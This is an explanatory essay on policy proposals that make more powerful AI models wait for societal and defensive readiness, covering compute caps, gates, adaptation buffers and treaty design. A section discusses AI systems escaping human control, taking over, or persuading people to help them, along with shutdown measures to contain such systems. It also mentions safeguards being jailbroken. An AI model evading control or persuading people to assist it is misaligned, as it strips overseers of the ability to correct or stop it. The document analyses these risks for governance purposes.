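# Societal and Defensive Readiness as a Condition for More Powerful AI Models

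## What does it mean to make AI progress wait for society to be ready?

Societal and defensive readiness is how well the world outside an AI company can withstand the harm that a more powerful AI model might cause or help people to cause. It includes the defences of computer networks, the ability to prevent and contain disease outbreaks, and the competence of the governments that would have to act in an emergency. Many researchers and some AI companies want to build up this readiness for its own sake. A smaller number of proposals make it a condition, allowing developers to train or release a more powerful model only once the outside world is prepared for it.

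An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts gradually using large amounts of data. A frontier model is one with general capability at or near the highest of its time.

### A limit that rises in steps

Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it exists, so plans for restraining AI development tend to start from training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, which inspectors can count in advance. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats total training compute as a key determinant of a model's capabilities, though it is still only a proxy for them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*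 (2025) also limits compute, but states a preference for limiting training by what the trained system can do. It estimates that a run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on sixteen H100s, a chip common in AI data centres. At the same rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take a week on 160,000 of those chips.

A halt based on this measure forbids any training run above a set number of FLOP. To enforce the limit, *The Closing Window* (2026) lists monitoring of chips, tracking of chip production so that new chips go only to monitored data centres, restrictions on research that would undermine the limit, and verification that lets each state check on its rivals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a figure above which no one may train. These four limits span a thousandfold range, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The compute thresholds that regulators have adopted do not require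 training to stop. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a former US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶.

A limit can also change over time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes one that rises gradually, with each increase following when the parties meet a "relaxation condition". A gate is the point at which the parties approve or refuse a higher limit or a more capable model.

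Suppose a group of states caps training at 10²⁶ FLOP and sets the next step at 3 × 10²⁶. Developers train up to the cap, testers examine the results, and after a year the states meet at the gate to check whether the conditions for raising the cap hold. If they do, the cap triples and everyone starts preparing for 9 × 10²⁶. If any condition fails, the cap stays where it is until the problem is fixed. The factor of three is based on *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), which advises developers to raise training compute by no more than about three times per increment and to test after each one. That advice is meant to catch surprises in the model and doesn't cover the state of the world. With threefold steps, going from the lowest proposed limit to the highest would take seven gates.

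The cap in the example slows progress without stopping it because, as Finke points out, better data and algorithms keep improving models under a fixed compute limit. If better algorithms triple what developers get out of each FLOP, a model trained at the old cap matches what the next step would have produced, even though no gate has opened. The draft agreement on superintelligence therefore provides for monitoring medium-sized runs, so that inspectors can follow algorithmic progress and adjust the limits. Algorithmic progress also means that being ready for "3 × 10²⁶ FLOP" has no fixed meaning, so the states would have to ask what a run of that size could produce that year.

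### What a gate can ask

The conditions at a gate can concern the model, its developer or everybody else. If the danger is that a model helps criminals break into computers, a condition on the model would cover what it can do, such as whether it can find and exploit unknown software flaws without an expert's help. A condition on the developer would cover how well the company protects the model's weights from theft and how reliably its safeguards block criminal requests.

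Companies already combine these two kinds of condition. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework in which certain levels of capability trigger stronger security and deployment controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

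A readiness criterion is a condition on the outside world, rather than on the model or its developer, that must be met to pass a gate. For the same software flaws, the condition would be that hospitals, banks and power companies can repair them before attackers get in. Only criteria of this kind make AI progress wait for society. A developer cannot meet them alone. It can run more tests or improve its own security, but it cannot repair the computers of every hospital. Even if it offers defenders help, its permission to proceed still depends on the work of people who may have no interest in the model.

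The word "preparedness" can blur the distinction. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework governs the company's own models and controls. Finke uses the word for every approach to reducing AI risk, from technical research on making AI systems safe to society's resilience against cyberattacks and economic upheaval. If a condition used Finke's definition, a research breakthrough could count as progress toward meeting it even if no hospital had changed anything.

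A policy can also include both restrictions on AI and measures to make society more resilient without making one depend on the other. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets out a mechanism for blocking dangerous deployments and separately recommends that governments strengthen society through measures such as screening orders for synthetic genes and hardening the software that runs the internet. A readiness criterion would link the two by lifting the block on a model when the defences worked.

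### Permission to do what?

The states in the example could let a company train its larger model but forbid it to use or release the model. Training a model, using it inside the company, offering it to the public through a service and publishing its weights are separate acts, and each exposes the world to risk in a different way.

Training a model doesn't give customers access to it, but outsiders could still be harmed if somebody steals or leaks the weights, or if the model does damage beyond the environment in which the company trains and tests it. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research indicating that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. A thief would have no reason to keep the model's safeguards on. One reason to ask about readiness before training is that defensive work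 started then can use more of the "adaptation buffer", the time between knowing that a dangerous capability is coming and that capability becoming widely available.

Internal use is harder for outsiders to judge. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that internal systems may have access no customer gets, such as the ability to change experimental code or launch new training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes governance of internal use as apparently absent and warns that competition may lead companies to keep more of their best systems to themselves. Public awareness campaigns and spam filters do little about a model the public never uses, so readiness for internal use would chiefly mean that a government would learn of trouble inside a company and could act on it.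 Internal use may also bring the next gate closer, because companies use their models to speed up AI research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* therefore treats research use as needing separate permission, and suggests that companies wait perhaps nine months after a model's training ends before using it for research.

When a company releases a model through a service, users' requests go to computers the company controls, so it can filter them, watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate, so society has to be ready for the misuse that these measures don't stop. If the company misjudges that readiness, it can at least partly correct the mistake by narrowing access again while defenders catch up. This is one advantage of staged release, in which a company widens access gradually.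 *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends staged release because it gives society more time to adapt.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies or make anyone install a correction. Anyone can download the model, run it privately and train it further, and people with bad intentions can remove its safeguards. Safety then depends almost entirely on outside defences, which must work for as long as copies exist, including against copies that other people have improved. A society might well be ready for a model offered as a service but not for the release of its weights. It may not have long to prepare, because Bengio and colleagues estimate that the leading open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

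### Where readiness enters into risk

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, most simply by multiplying them. A more capable model can raise either one, and so can the condition of the society that uses it or is exposed to it. Vulnerability means background conditions that make a society more likely to suffer from a given hazard, such as hospitals running on software that nobody maintains any more. Societal resilience has the opposite effect. Bengio and colleagues define it as the ability of a society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. For example, a second login step helps an organisation resist a cyberattack, splitting up its network lets it keep essential functions running during an attack, and offline backups help it recover. The same model can therefore pose a modest risk to one country and a grave risk to another.

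*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) distinguishes coping capacity, which allows a society to respond and recover right after a shock, from adaptive capacity, which reduces risk over the longer term. It notes a tension between them, because coping preserves a system that adaptation may need to change. For example, a hospital that restores its old computers from backup overnight has coped well but remains as exposed as it was before. Resilience in one sector can also depend on another. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Sandy in 2012, after which New York's airports resumed work fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because road and rail problems kept staff from getting to work. If each sector were assessed separately, all of them could pass a readiness check even though a failure in one would disrupt another.

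Multiplying the probability of a loss by its size is a poor guide by itself when the worst case is ruin. A 10% chance of losing £100 million and a 0.1% chance of losing £10 billion both give an expected loss of £10 million, but a firm might survive the smaller loss and not the larger.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

To find where society can act, Bernardi and colleagues break the path to harm into five links: somebody develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. Restrictions on models act on development and spread. Adaptation, their term for society's response, acts on the other three links by avoiding harmful use, defending against it when it happens, or remedying the damage. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of them, compares this division to climate policy, where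 countries cut emissions and also build flood defences.

Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive messages tailored to particular people. The criminal uses a general-purpose model to write these messages to a company's staff and breaks into its systems. If the company makes weapons, the criminal might sell its secrets to a foreign state. The state could then copy a weapon or learn its weaknesses, and people could die as a result.

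Companies can avoid the attempt by making the names and contact details of their staff harder to find, and a credible threat of punishment can deter criminals. A company can defend against the messages by training its staff, installing tools that flag suspicious emails, and restricting the most sensitive files to a few people who need a colleague's approval to open them. To remedy a successful theft, it can plant false documents among the real ones beforehand, so that the buyer cannot trust what he has bought. Governments can also make working for the foreign state less attractive to people with the unwritten know-how.

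The labels refer to which link in the causal chain to harm a measure weakens, not when someone takes it. Planting false documents is a remedy, but it works only if they are on the server before the thief arrives. Punishment comes after the crime, but it counts as avoidance because the prospect of it deters. For a gate, this means that all the measures, including remedies, have to be in place before the model is released.

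In an invented example, there is a 50% chance in a given year that criminals target the weapons maker, a 20% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a loss of £100 million if it does. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × £100 million, or £10 million. Criminals then use a new model to write more convincing messages, which doubles the success rate to 40% and the expected loss to £20 million. Training and warning tools that bring the success rate back to 20% also bring the expected loss back to £10 million. If hidden contact details also cut the chance of an attempt to 40%, and false documents cut the loss from a successful attempt to £60 million, the expected loss falls to £4.8 million, less than half of what it was before the new model. The argument for readiness criteria assumes that something like this is possible across a whole society, but the real numbers are mostly missing. Bengio and colleagues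 find little concrete evidence on how well resilience measures work against AI-related harm, and Bernardi and colleagues make no claim for the merits of the particular measures in their examples.

Bernardi and colleagues take as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread, and ask what society can do about the consequences. They see adaptation as a complement to restrictions on models, and they do not propose a readiness criterion either. Such a criterion would make development or spread wait until society can deal with the consequences well enough.

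Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to repeatedly identify and assess risks, work out possible responses, put them into practice and measure whether they work. This definition suggests that a readiness criterion could test for more than a list of defences. A country could have good defences against last year's phishing but no way to notice next year's threat. It could also notice the threat and know how to respond, but fail to act. Bernardi and colleagues recall that society took decades to bring in measures against smoking after people widely understood its harms.

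## Why should permission depend on the world and not only on the model?

The case for readiness criteria is that the same capability does more harm in some societies than in others. *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes an example from October 2026. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public before the updates containing them reached users, so an attacker could study each fix to find the flaw it repaired while users were still exposed. This skill would be almost useless if updates reached everyone as soon as the fixes became public, but the same attack would work for years on an office computer that nobody updates. Tests of the model would give the same result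 in both cases, so they cannot measure how much harm it would do.

The rest of the argument is that a capability only a few companies have today gets cheaper and spreads, so restrictions on models protect people less over time. Before it spreads, people who know what is coming have some time to build defences. On this argument, a more powerful model should be delayed until they have built them. There is good evidence that capabilities spread, and few people object to building defences. People mostly disagree about whether to delay the next model.

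### Why restrictions on models wear out

Training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, according to Bernardi and colleagues, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. A rule covering every model trained with at least as much compute as GPT-3 would have applied to one company in 2020 and about thirty organisations in 2024. Such a rule might eventually apply to private individuals, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable.

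Safeguards inside models protect less as the number of developers grows, because some developers leave them out to avoid making their product worse. Restrictions also block good uses. A model without virology knowledge is less useful to a terrorist, but also to a student or a doctor.

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, explains why some restrictions lose their effect faster than others. A policy with a "frontier target" applies to whichever systems are most capable at the time. These need enormous numbers of chips, so a government can track who is building them. A policy with a "fixed-capability target" applies to a set level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid or make smallpox in a garage. Reaching that level may be extremely expensive at first, but the price then falls quickly.

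Toner, an AI policy researcher, compares this to an imaginary world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She estimates that a task that requires a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the gap was a year or less.

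A cap on training compute limits the most advanced models, while the criminal use that worries people usually depends on a fixed level of capability. Refusing to raise the cap can delay that capability only if no model already has it, which affects where a gate should go.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that society is not set up to prevent them. She proposes making the most of the adaptation buffer, the time between the first clear forecast of a capability and its spread, and rejects the conclusion that governments must prevent that spread indefinitely.

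There are two ways to lengthen a buffer. One is to delay its end by keeping new frontier models private while openly available equivalents follow months or years later. Toner supports limited restrictions for this purpose. The other is to start it earlier through better forecasting. For example, AI companies have started running uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with the work of making a biological weapon. A company that finds a small but growing effect can warn everyone else before it becomes large.

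For cybersecurity, Toner suggests teaching the operators of critical infrastructure about the attacks they are likely to face and helping them change their practices. Developers could also build the best models into widely used defensive software before attackers get equally good ones, and governments could plan for recovery across the whole economy. For biology, her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. She is not an expert in either field and offers these suggestions as a sketch. Most of these measures do not require AI, so the plan is broader than using good AI to defeat bad AI.

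She does not promise that it will work. A new technique could suddenly make already widely available models much better at hacking, or infrastructure operators could find the changes too difficult. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she would not be optimistic about society's chances.

Toner wants to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities a little and to work urgently in the time gained, but she does not propose holding back the next model until that work is done. Anyone who uses adaptation buffers to justify a readiness criterion is adding that requirement to her argument.

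### How long is a buffer now?

The easiest part of the buffer to measure is the lag between the best closed models and the open-weight models that match them. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that this lag had averaged four months since January on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In October 2025, it had estimated a lag of about three months.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models lag the frontier in cyberattack capability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its earlier internal evaluations. It tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. The model performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on narrow tasks. On simulated networks, which take a longer series of steps to attack, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October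 2026, but it used different tests and a newer model, so its figure doesn't show that the gap has widened. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that the open models are much cheaper to run.

These figures could be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that the private results may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside companies that may serve a degraded version. Open models can also be clearly weaker than the best closed ones even when the lag is short. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a common index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, while the best closed model scored 60. CAISI, the US government's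 AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. But for defenders preparing against one particular capability, the lag in months is the relevant measure.

The length of a buffer is roughly

buffer = warning + lag + hold,

where the warning is the time between a clear forecast and the first model with the capability, and the hold is any extra delay that a gate imposes on every developer. Suppose defenders get three months' warning. With AISI's lag of four to seven months, they have seven to ten months in total. The table gives the result for defences that take different lengths of time to build. The warning and the building times are invented.

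| Time needed to build the defence | No hold (buffer of 7–10 months) | 6-month hold (13–16 months) | 12-month hold (19–22 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | ready in time | ready in time | ready in time |
| 12 months | 2–5 months late | ready in time | ready in time |
| 18 months | 8–11 months late | 2–5 months late | ready in time |
| 5 years | 50–53 months late | 44–47 months late | 38–41 months late |

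A hold therefore makes the most difference to defences that take one or two years. Quick ones don't need it, and a year's hold still leaves the slowest ones more than three years late.

At least one buffer may already have ended. Toner wrote in 2025 that defenders had entered the buffer for models that help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were on the cusp of giving meaningful help. If open models trail in biology by about as much as they do generally, they probably reached that level before the end of 2025. The lag in biology could be longer, but nobody should rely on the extra time without checking that it exists.

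### What a hold adds

The table assumes that the hold applies to everyone. If one company keeps its new model private for a year while open developers carry on as before, anyone can download an equivalent model after four to seven months. The company has prevented misuse of its own service during those months, but the buffer ends when it would have anyway. Withholding the model would help more if open developers rely on copying released models, since it would slow them too.

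A cap on training compute could cover open developers too. But if better algorithms let developers reach the capability under the cap after eight months, a twelve-month hold adds only eight months. A hold also helps only against threats that somebody has already identified. If states pause for a year before anyone has thought of a new kind of attack, the attack and the warning of it both arrive a year later, so the buffer between them is no longer than before.

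Even if holding back a model prevents harm, it is worthwhile only when that harm exceeds the benefits lost. Suppose a model's new capability would cause an expected £100 million of harm for each month it is available without defences, and each month of delay loses £60 million in benefits. Until the defences are ready, each month of delay saves a net £40 million. Once they are ready, and assuming they work completely, further delay prevents no harm and still loses £60 million a month. The best day to release the model is therefore the day the defences are ready. Since nobody knows that date in advance, this is a reason to make release conditional on the defences being ready rather than set a fixed delay.

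If the lost benefits were £150 million a month, however, releasing the model at once would be better, even with no defences. The last step of the argument therefore holds only if the expected harm is large, or if the worst case is so bad that averages are a poor guide. A condition also has no end date, so the model would be held back indefinitely if nobody did the defensive work.

### Why not build resilience and skip the gate?

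Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, want governments to make resilience their main strategy against catastrophic risks from AI. They also reject calculations like the one above. They argue that there are no similar past events from which to estimate the risk, and that forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that help however AI turns out, such as early warning systems, more technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers.

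In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the two computer scientists argue against "extraordinary" interventions. An intervention is more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal processes of government. A readiness gate would do the first two. Whether it did the third would depend on how it was adopted, since a legislature could pass it as a law with published conditions, or a president could impose it by order.

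Their main practical objection is that restrictions gain a few months at most. To gain more time, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even access to capable models through services, probably by licensing. They expect demands for such restrictions to grow with each new model and each new technology. Their example is encryption, which the US government once tried to control through export rules and hidden access for investigators. The government later dropped the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They also regard restriction as brittle, because one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat it, and a society that had relied on it would have few other defences.

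Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people have already adapted to tools that find software flaws far faster than any human can. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge numbers of strange inputs until something breaks. They are free to download, and defenders use them routinely. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that things went less smoothly in the internet's early years, when fifteen-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites. They think it plausible that government action to improve security could have reduced the damage.

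A few months matter more than this objection suggests, because six extra months would nearly double a seven-month buffer. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare.

The theory of slow adoption also gives some support to a readiness condition. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that new technology takes decades to spread because organisations are slow to change how they work. The later essay adds that attackers do not have to go through this process. Since hospitals and power companies do, criminals might get a capability long before hospitals get the defence against it.

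If permission to release more powerful models doesn't depend on defensive work, it is unclear who will do that work. Narayanan and Kapoor blame the US government's poor record on resilience on accumulated vetoes and procedures. A gate would give AI companies a financial reason to want defences finished, and perhaps to help pay for them. It would also give them a reason to lobby for easy criteria, and it would not make any government agency more competent. The objection to extraordinary measures seems to me strongest against long or open-ended holds, which need the most enforcement and depend most on governments doing their part, and much weaker against a six-month hold to finish work already under way.

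### What if the defences are never ready?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that states should keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards into models, because attackers have a lasting advantage in biology and against critical infrastructure. A pathogen copies itself while scientists are still working on a cure. Infrastructure often runs on software that goes unrepaired for years or decades, because the system cannot stop for an update or the software's maker has gone out of business.

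If they are right, requiring every power company to repair its software first would amount to a ban lasting years. Toner replies that a long ban would also fail. Tracking chips can limit who builds a cluster of hundreds of thousands of them, but it cannot stop somebody from putting eight in a basement. If repairs are slow and powerful AI spreads quickly, neither waiting nor restriction will be enough. Readiness would then have to rest partly on measures that work without the repairs, such as the backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid that Bernardi and colleagues mention.

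The two sides are partly discussing different systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think that automated searches for flaws tend to favour defenders, who can search their own systems first. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be more resilient. The Firefox result suggests that even browsers are vulnerable between the publication of a fix and its delivery. Open models can also help with defence. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach by OpenAI's systems. A critic in the same article replies that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, cannot change their tactics in a week.

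Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that rival states would honour a voluntary halt, because their militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. A hold that waits for readiness has the same problem, because it adds its full length to the buffer only if everyone observes it.

### Does readiness matter if humans lose control?

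The danger considered so far comes from people misusing a model, but an AI system might also act outside anyone's control. Such a system could do damage before it becomes cheap or reaches criminals, so the buffer no longer includes the lag, only the warning and the hold. With three months' warning and no hold, society would have three months to prepare. Because the damage could begin inside the company, society would have to be ready for this danger before the company trains the model or uses it internally.

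Toner limits her argument to misuse. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to tools that make criminals more powerful but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would help with such machines. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people may have only one chance to keep control of such a system, because if they lose it, they may be unable to return to a safer one. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic loss of control a speculative risk. They argue that the main protection lies outside the model anyway, and that defences against human attackers would also help against a misbehaving AI system.

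In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) makes the most detailed case that resilience would still matter. He argues that in some incidents where regaining control would otherwise be impossible, preparation can make it possible, though still extremely costly. For example, robots could have a hardware check that stops them unless human-controlled equipment regularly renews their permission to work, and power stations could have physical shutdown controls that no cyberattack can bypass. Such measures would rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a far more intelligent system could not get around.

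Other preparations would help people survive the response. Stopping a widespread AI system might require shutting down networks or even electricity, and Gruetzemacher expects the most extreme measures to disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. A government with food reserves and backup medical supplies would be more willing to order a shutdown in time. He suggests a credible threat of shutdown might also deter an AI system from trying to take control.

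These measures are still proposals. Gruetzemacher does not cover how to detect an incident or confirm that it is real, and his examples assume that systems which are secure today would withstand a superintelligent attacker. An AI system might also persuade people to help it, which a locked switch does not prevent. Gruetzemacher presents resilience as easier to achieve politically than slowing AI development, and does not make development conditional on it. But refitting robots and power stations would take time. If the measures are needed before the first dangerous system exists, only a longer warning or a hold on development can provide that time.

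A readiness criterion for loss of control could therefore be whether a government can shut down the relevant infrastructure and keep people alive while it is off. Meeting this criterion would reduce the damage from an incident that people can still contain. But it would give no evidence that they could contain the next model, so the decision to train that model would still depend heavily on tests of its predecessors and of the developer's controls.

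## Which proposals would tie the next step to preparedness, and by what rule?

Plans for slowing down AI describe the stop in much more detail than the restart. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI systems, finds that current provisions for stopping AI almost entirely neglect structured reopening, in which a system returns in stages as the evidence allows. Proposals for international agreements have a similar gap, which Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, tries to fill in his 2026 paper. Finke would require society to be better prepared before development speeds up again, which is only a hope in several other plans, but he leaves open what counts as prepared.

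### An agreement between states that cannot stop each other

Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China sign an agreement capping the compute used in any training run. Some states outside the agreement can develop less advanced AI. The members cannot switch off one another's data centres, so a member that breaks the cap mainly risks its reputation. He also assumes that the members fear AI about as much as states feared nuclear war in the 1960s but expect large economic gains from it, and that the United States leads China by about seven months. Under these assumptions a condition cannot be very demanding, because a state that finds it unacceptable can ignore the cap.

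He looked for models in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them contains criteria that would end the whole treaty once met. Most regulate how a state may leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear forces, ran for 15 years with a possible five-year extension. Either side could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" endangered its supreme interests. The Biological Weapons Convention has no end date, but a similar clause lets a state leave on three months' notice. Negotiators therefore have very little treaty wording to copy for deciding that a danger has passed.

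Finke judges possible relaxation conditions by four tests:

- **Accuracy:** the condition holds only when the danger has really fallen, even though companies may try to meet it on paper and other actors may try to keep the cap in place.
- **Verifiability:** everyone can tell whether the condition holds, from evidence that all members trust.
- **Sovereignty:** each state keeps enough control over its own policy, including a plausible way out.
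- **Precedent:** similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Accuracy and verifiability often conflict. Inspectors can easily count the hospitals that keep offline backups, for example, but the count doesn't show whether those hospitals could treat patients during an attack. A judgement about the whole health system would be more accurate, but the members would be more likely to dispute it.

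The table gives Finke's grades, which are his own judgements.

| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
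| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be set later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

(For an agreement with no condition, his text rates precedent as low, not medium.)

Progress in preparedness is the only option with a high grade for accuracy. A time limit is easy to check and familiar from other treaties, but it doesn't measure the danger. The grades for an absence of incidents look generous, mainly because a year without incidents from today's models is weak evidence about more powerful ones. Finke himself also warns that it can be unclear whether an AI system, its user or its maker caused a harm, and that somebody who wants to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose. If the condition is a global project that a particular state must join, that state can keep the cap in force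 by staying out.

### What would count as progress?

Finke sketches several ways to test preparedness. A council of experts could estimate the risk of catastrophe with and without the agreement, or judge progress on a list of open problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The condition could also require AI systems with mathematical proofs of safety, a model whose outputs researchers can explain completely, or a model that gives no harmful answers when well-paid testers spend a fixed amount of time trying to get them.

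An experiment he cites shows how such a test can mislead. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get a protected model to answer ten harmful requests, and nobody succeeded with all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Defences outside the model could likewise hold up against a selected group of attackers but fail against everybody else.

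Only one of the conditions Finke sketches concerns the outside world. Under it, each state would submit a report in a set format, with plans for AI's effects at home, such as job losses, and for how it would act internationally. A government could meet this condition just by submitting the report. Finke recommends none of these conditions and calls how to determine preparedness an open problem, so his high grade for accuracy applies to a condition that nobody has written yet.

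### Five years first, conditions later

Finke recommends starting with a five-year cap because nobody can specify adequate preparedness today. During that time, the members would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap, which would need the members' approval. The conditions must cover preparedness for AI systems acting outside human control, for catastrophic misuse and for catastrophic changes in society. If the members cannot agree on them after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.

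Finke models this on the treaties that protect the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 mostly committed states to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins, Finke wants the limits first and would postpone only the conditions for relaxing them.

A member could also leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. He has in mind an outside state that gets enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before the new one opened. If there were no such outsider, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

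Under a cap on compute alone, models could still become much more capable over five years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If that trend continued, after five years a training run capped at 10²⁶ FLOP could produce a model as capable as one that would have taken about 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the start. With threefold steps, that is equivalent to passing five gates before the first readiness criterion applies. Progress might slow because researchers also need compute to test new algorithms, but Finke's assumed agreement does not restrict their research.

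The recommendation also favours members who want the cap to end, because they can reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the agreement to expire. Finke suggests that agreement among only some members could be enough to move to the next phase. This would prevent a single state from blocking the conditions, but an outvoted state might leave or break the cap.

### What do the other plans wait for?

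Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with human extinction from AI, wrote the draft agreement on superintelligence. It would halt the most advanced training and restrict research, potentially for decades. It also describes a 2025 public statement that called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. People may want a technology that their hospitals and governments cannot cope with, so public support doesn't show that a society is ready.

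MIRI's suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions mostly concern alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They include a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems and a consensus that its methods work. They may also include strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored AI project. World leaders "may also wish" to require progress on unemployment, concentration of power and international instability, so a prepared society is optional in the MIRI agreement. Scher and his colleagues doubt that better defences could be enough, because they think at least one new technology will almost certainly be catastrophically dangerous and too hard to defend against. If they are right, a readiness criterion that covered this technology could never be met.

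*Coordinated Pausing*, an older plan that Alaga and Schuett published in 2023, would have a developer pause when its model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause related work. They would resume after someone has analysed the capability and put adequate safety precautions in place. The plan does not require organisations outside AI development, such as power companies, to be ready before work resumes.

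*How to pace the US frontier* proposes starting with a pause in which companies use all their compute to run existing models for customers (inference). AI Futures Project regards this as a stopgap until other measures allow training to resume. For example, companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish. Such a rule would require competent auditors inside the companies, but it would not require society to be prepared.

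In the same plan, the AI Futures Project prefers a ceiling on risk in the long run. Independent assessors would estimate the existential risk from each company's work, and the government would require it to stay below a limit such as 1% per month. That limit is very high, since three companies at 1% per month would together reach a risk of about 42% in eighteen months. If assessors believe that a government could shut down a dangerous system in time, they can lower their estimate, so society's readiness could let a company go further while staying below the limit. But the company could also lower the estimate by improving its own controls instead. The AI Futures Project mentions misuse and job losses as other reasons to slow down, but its plan focuses on existential risk.

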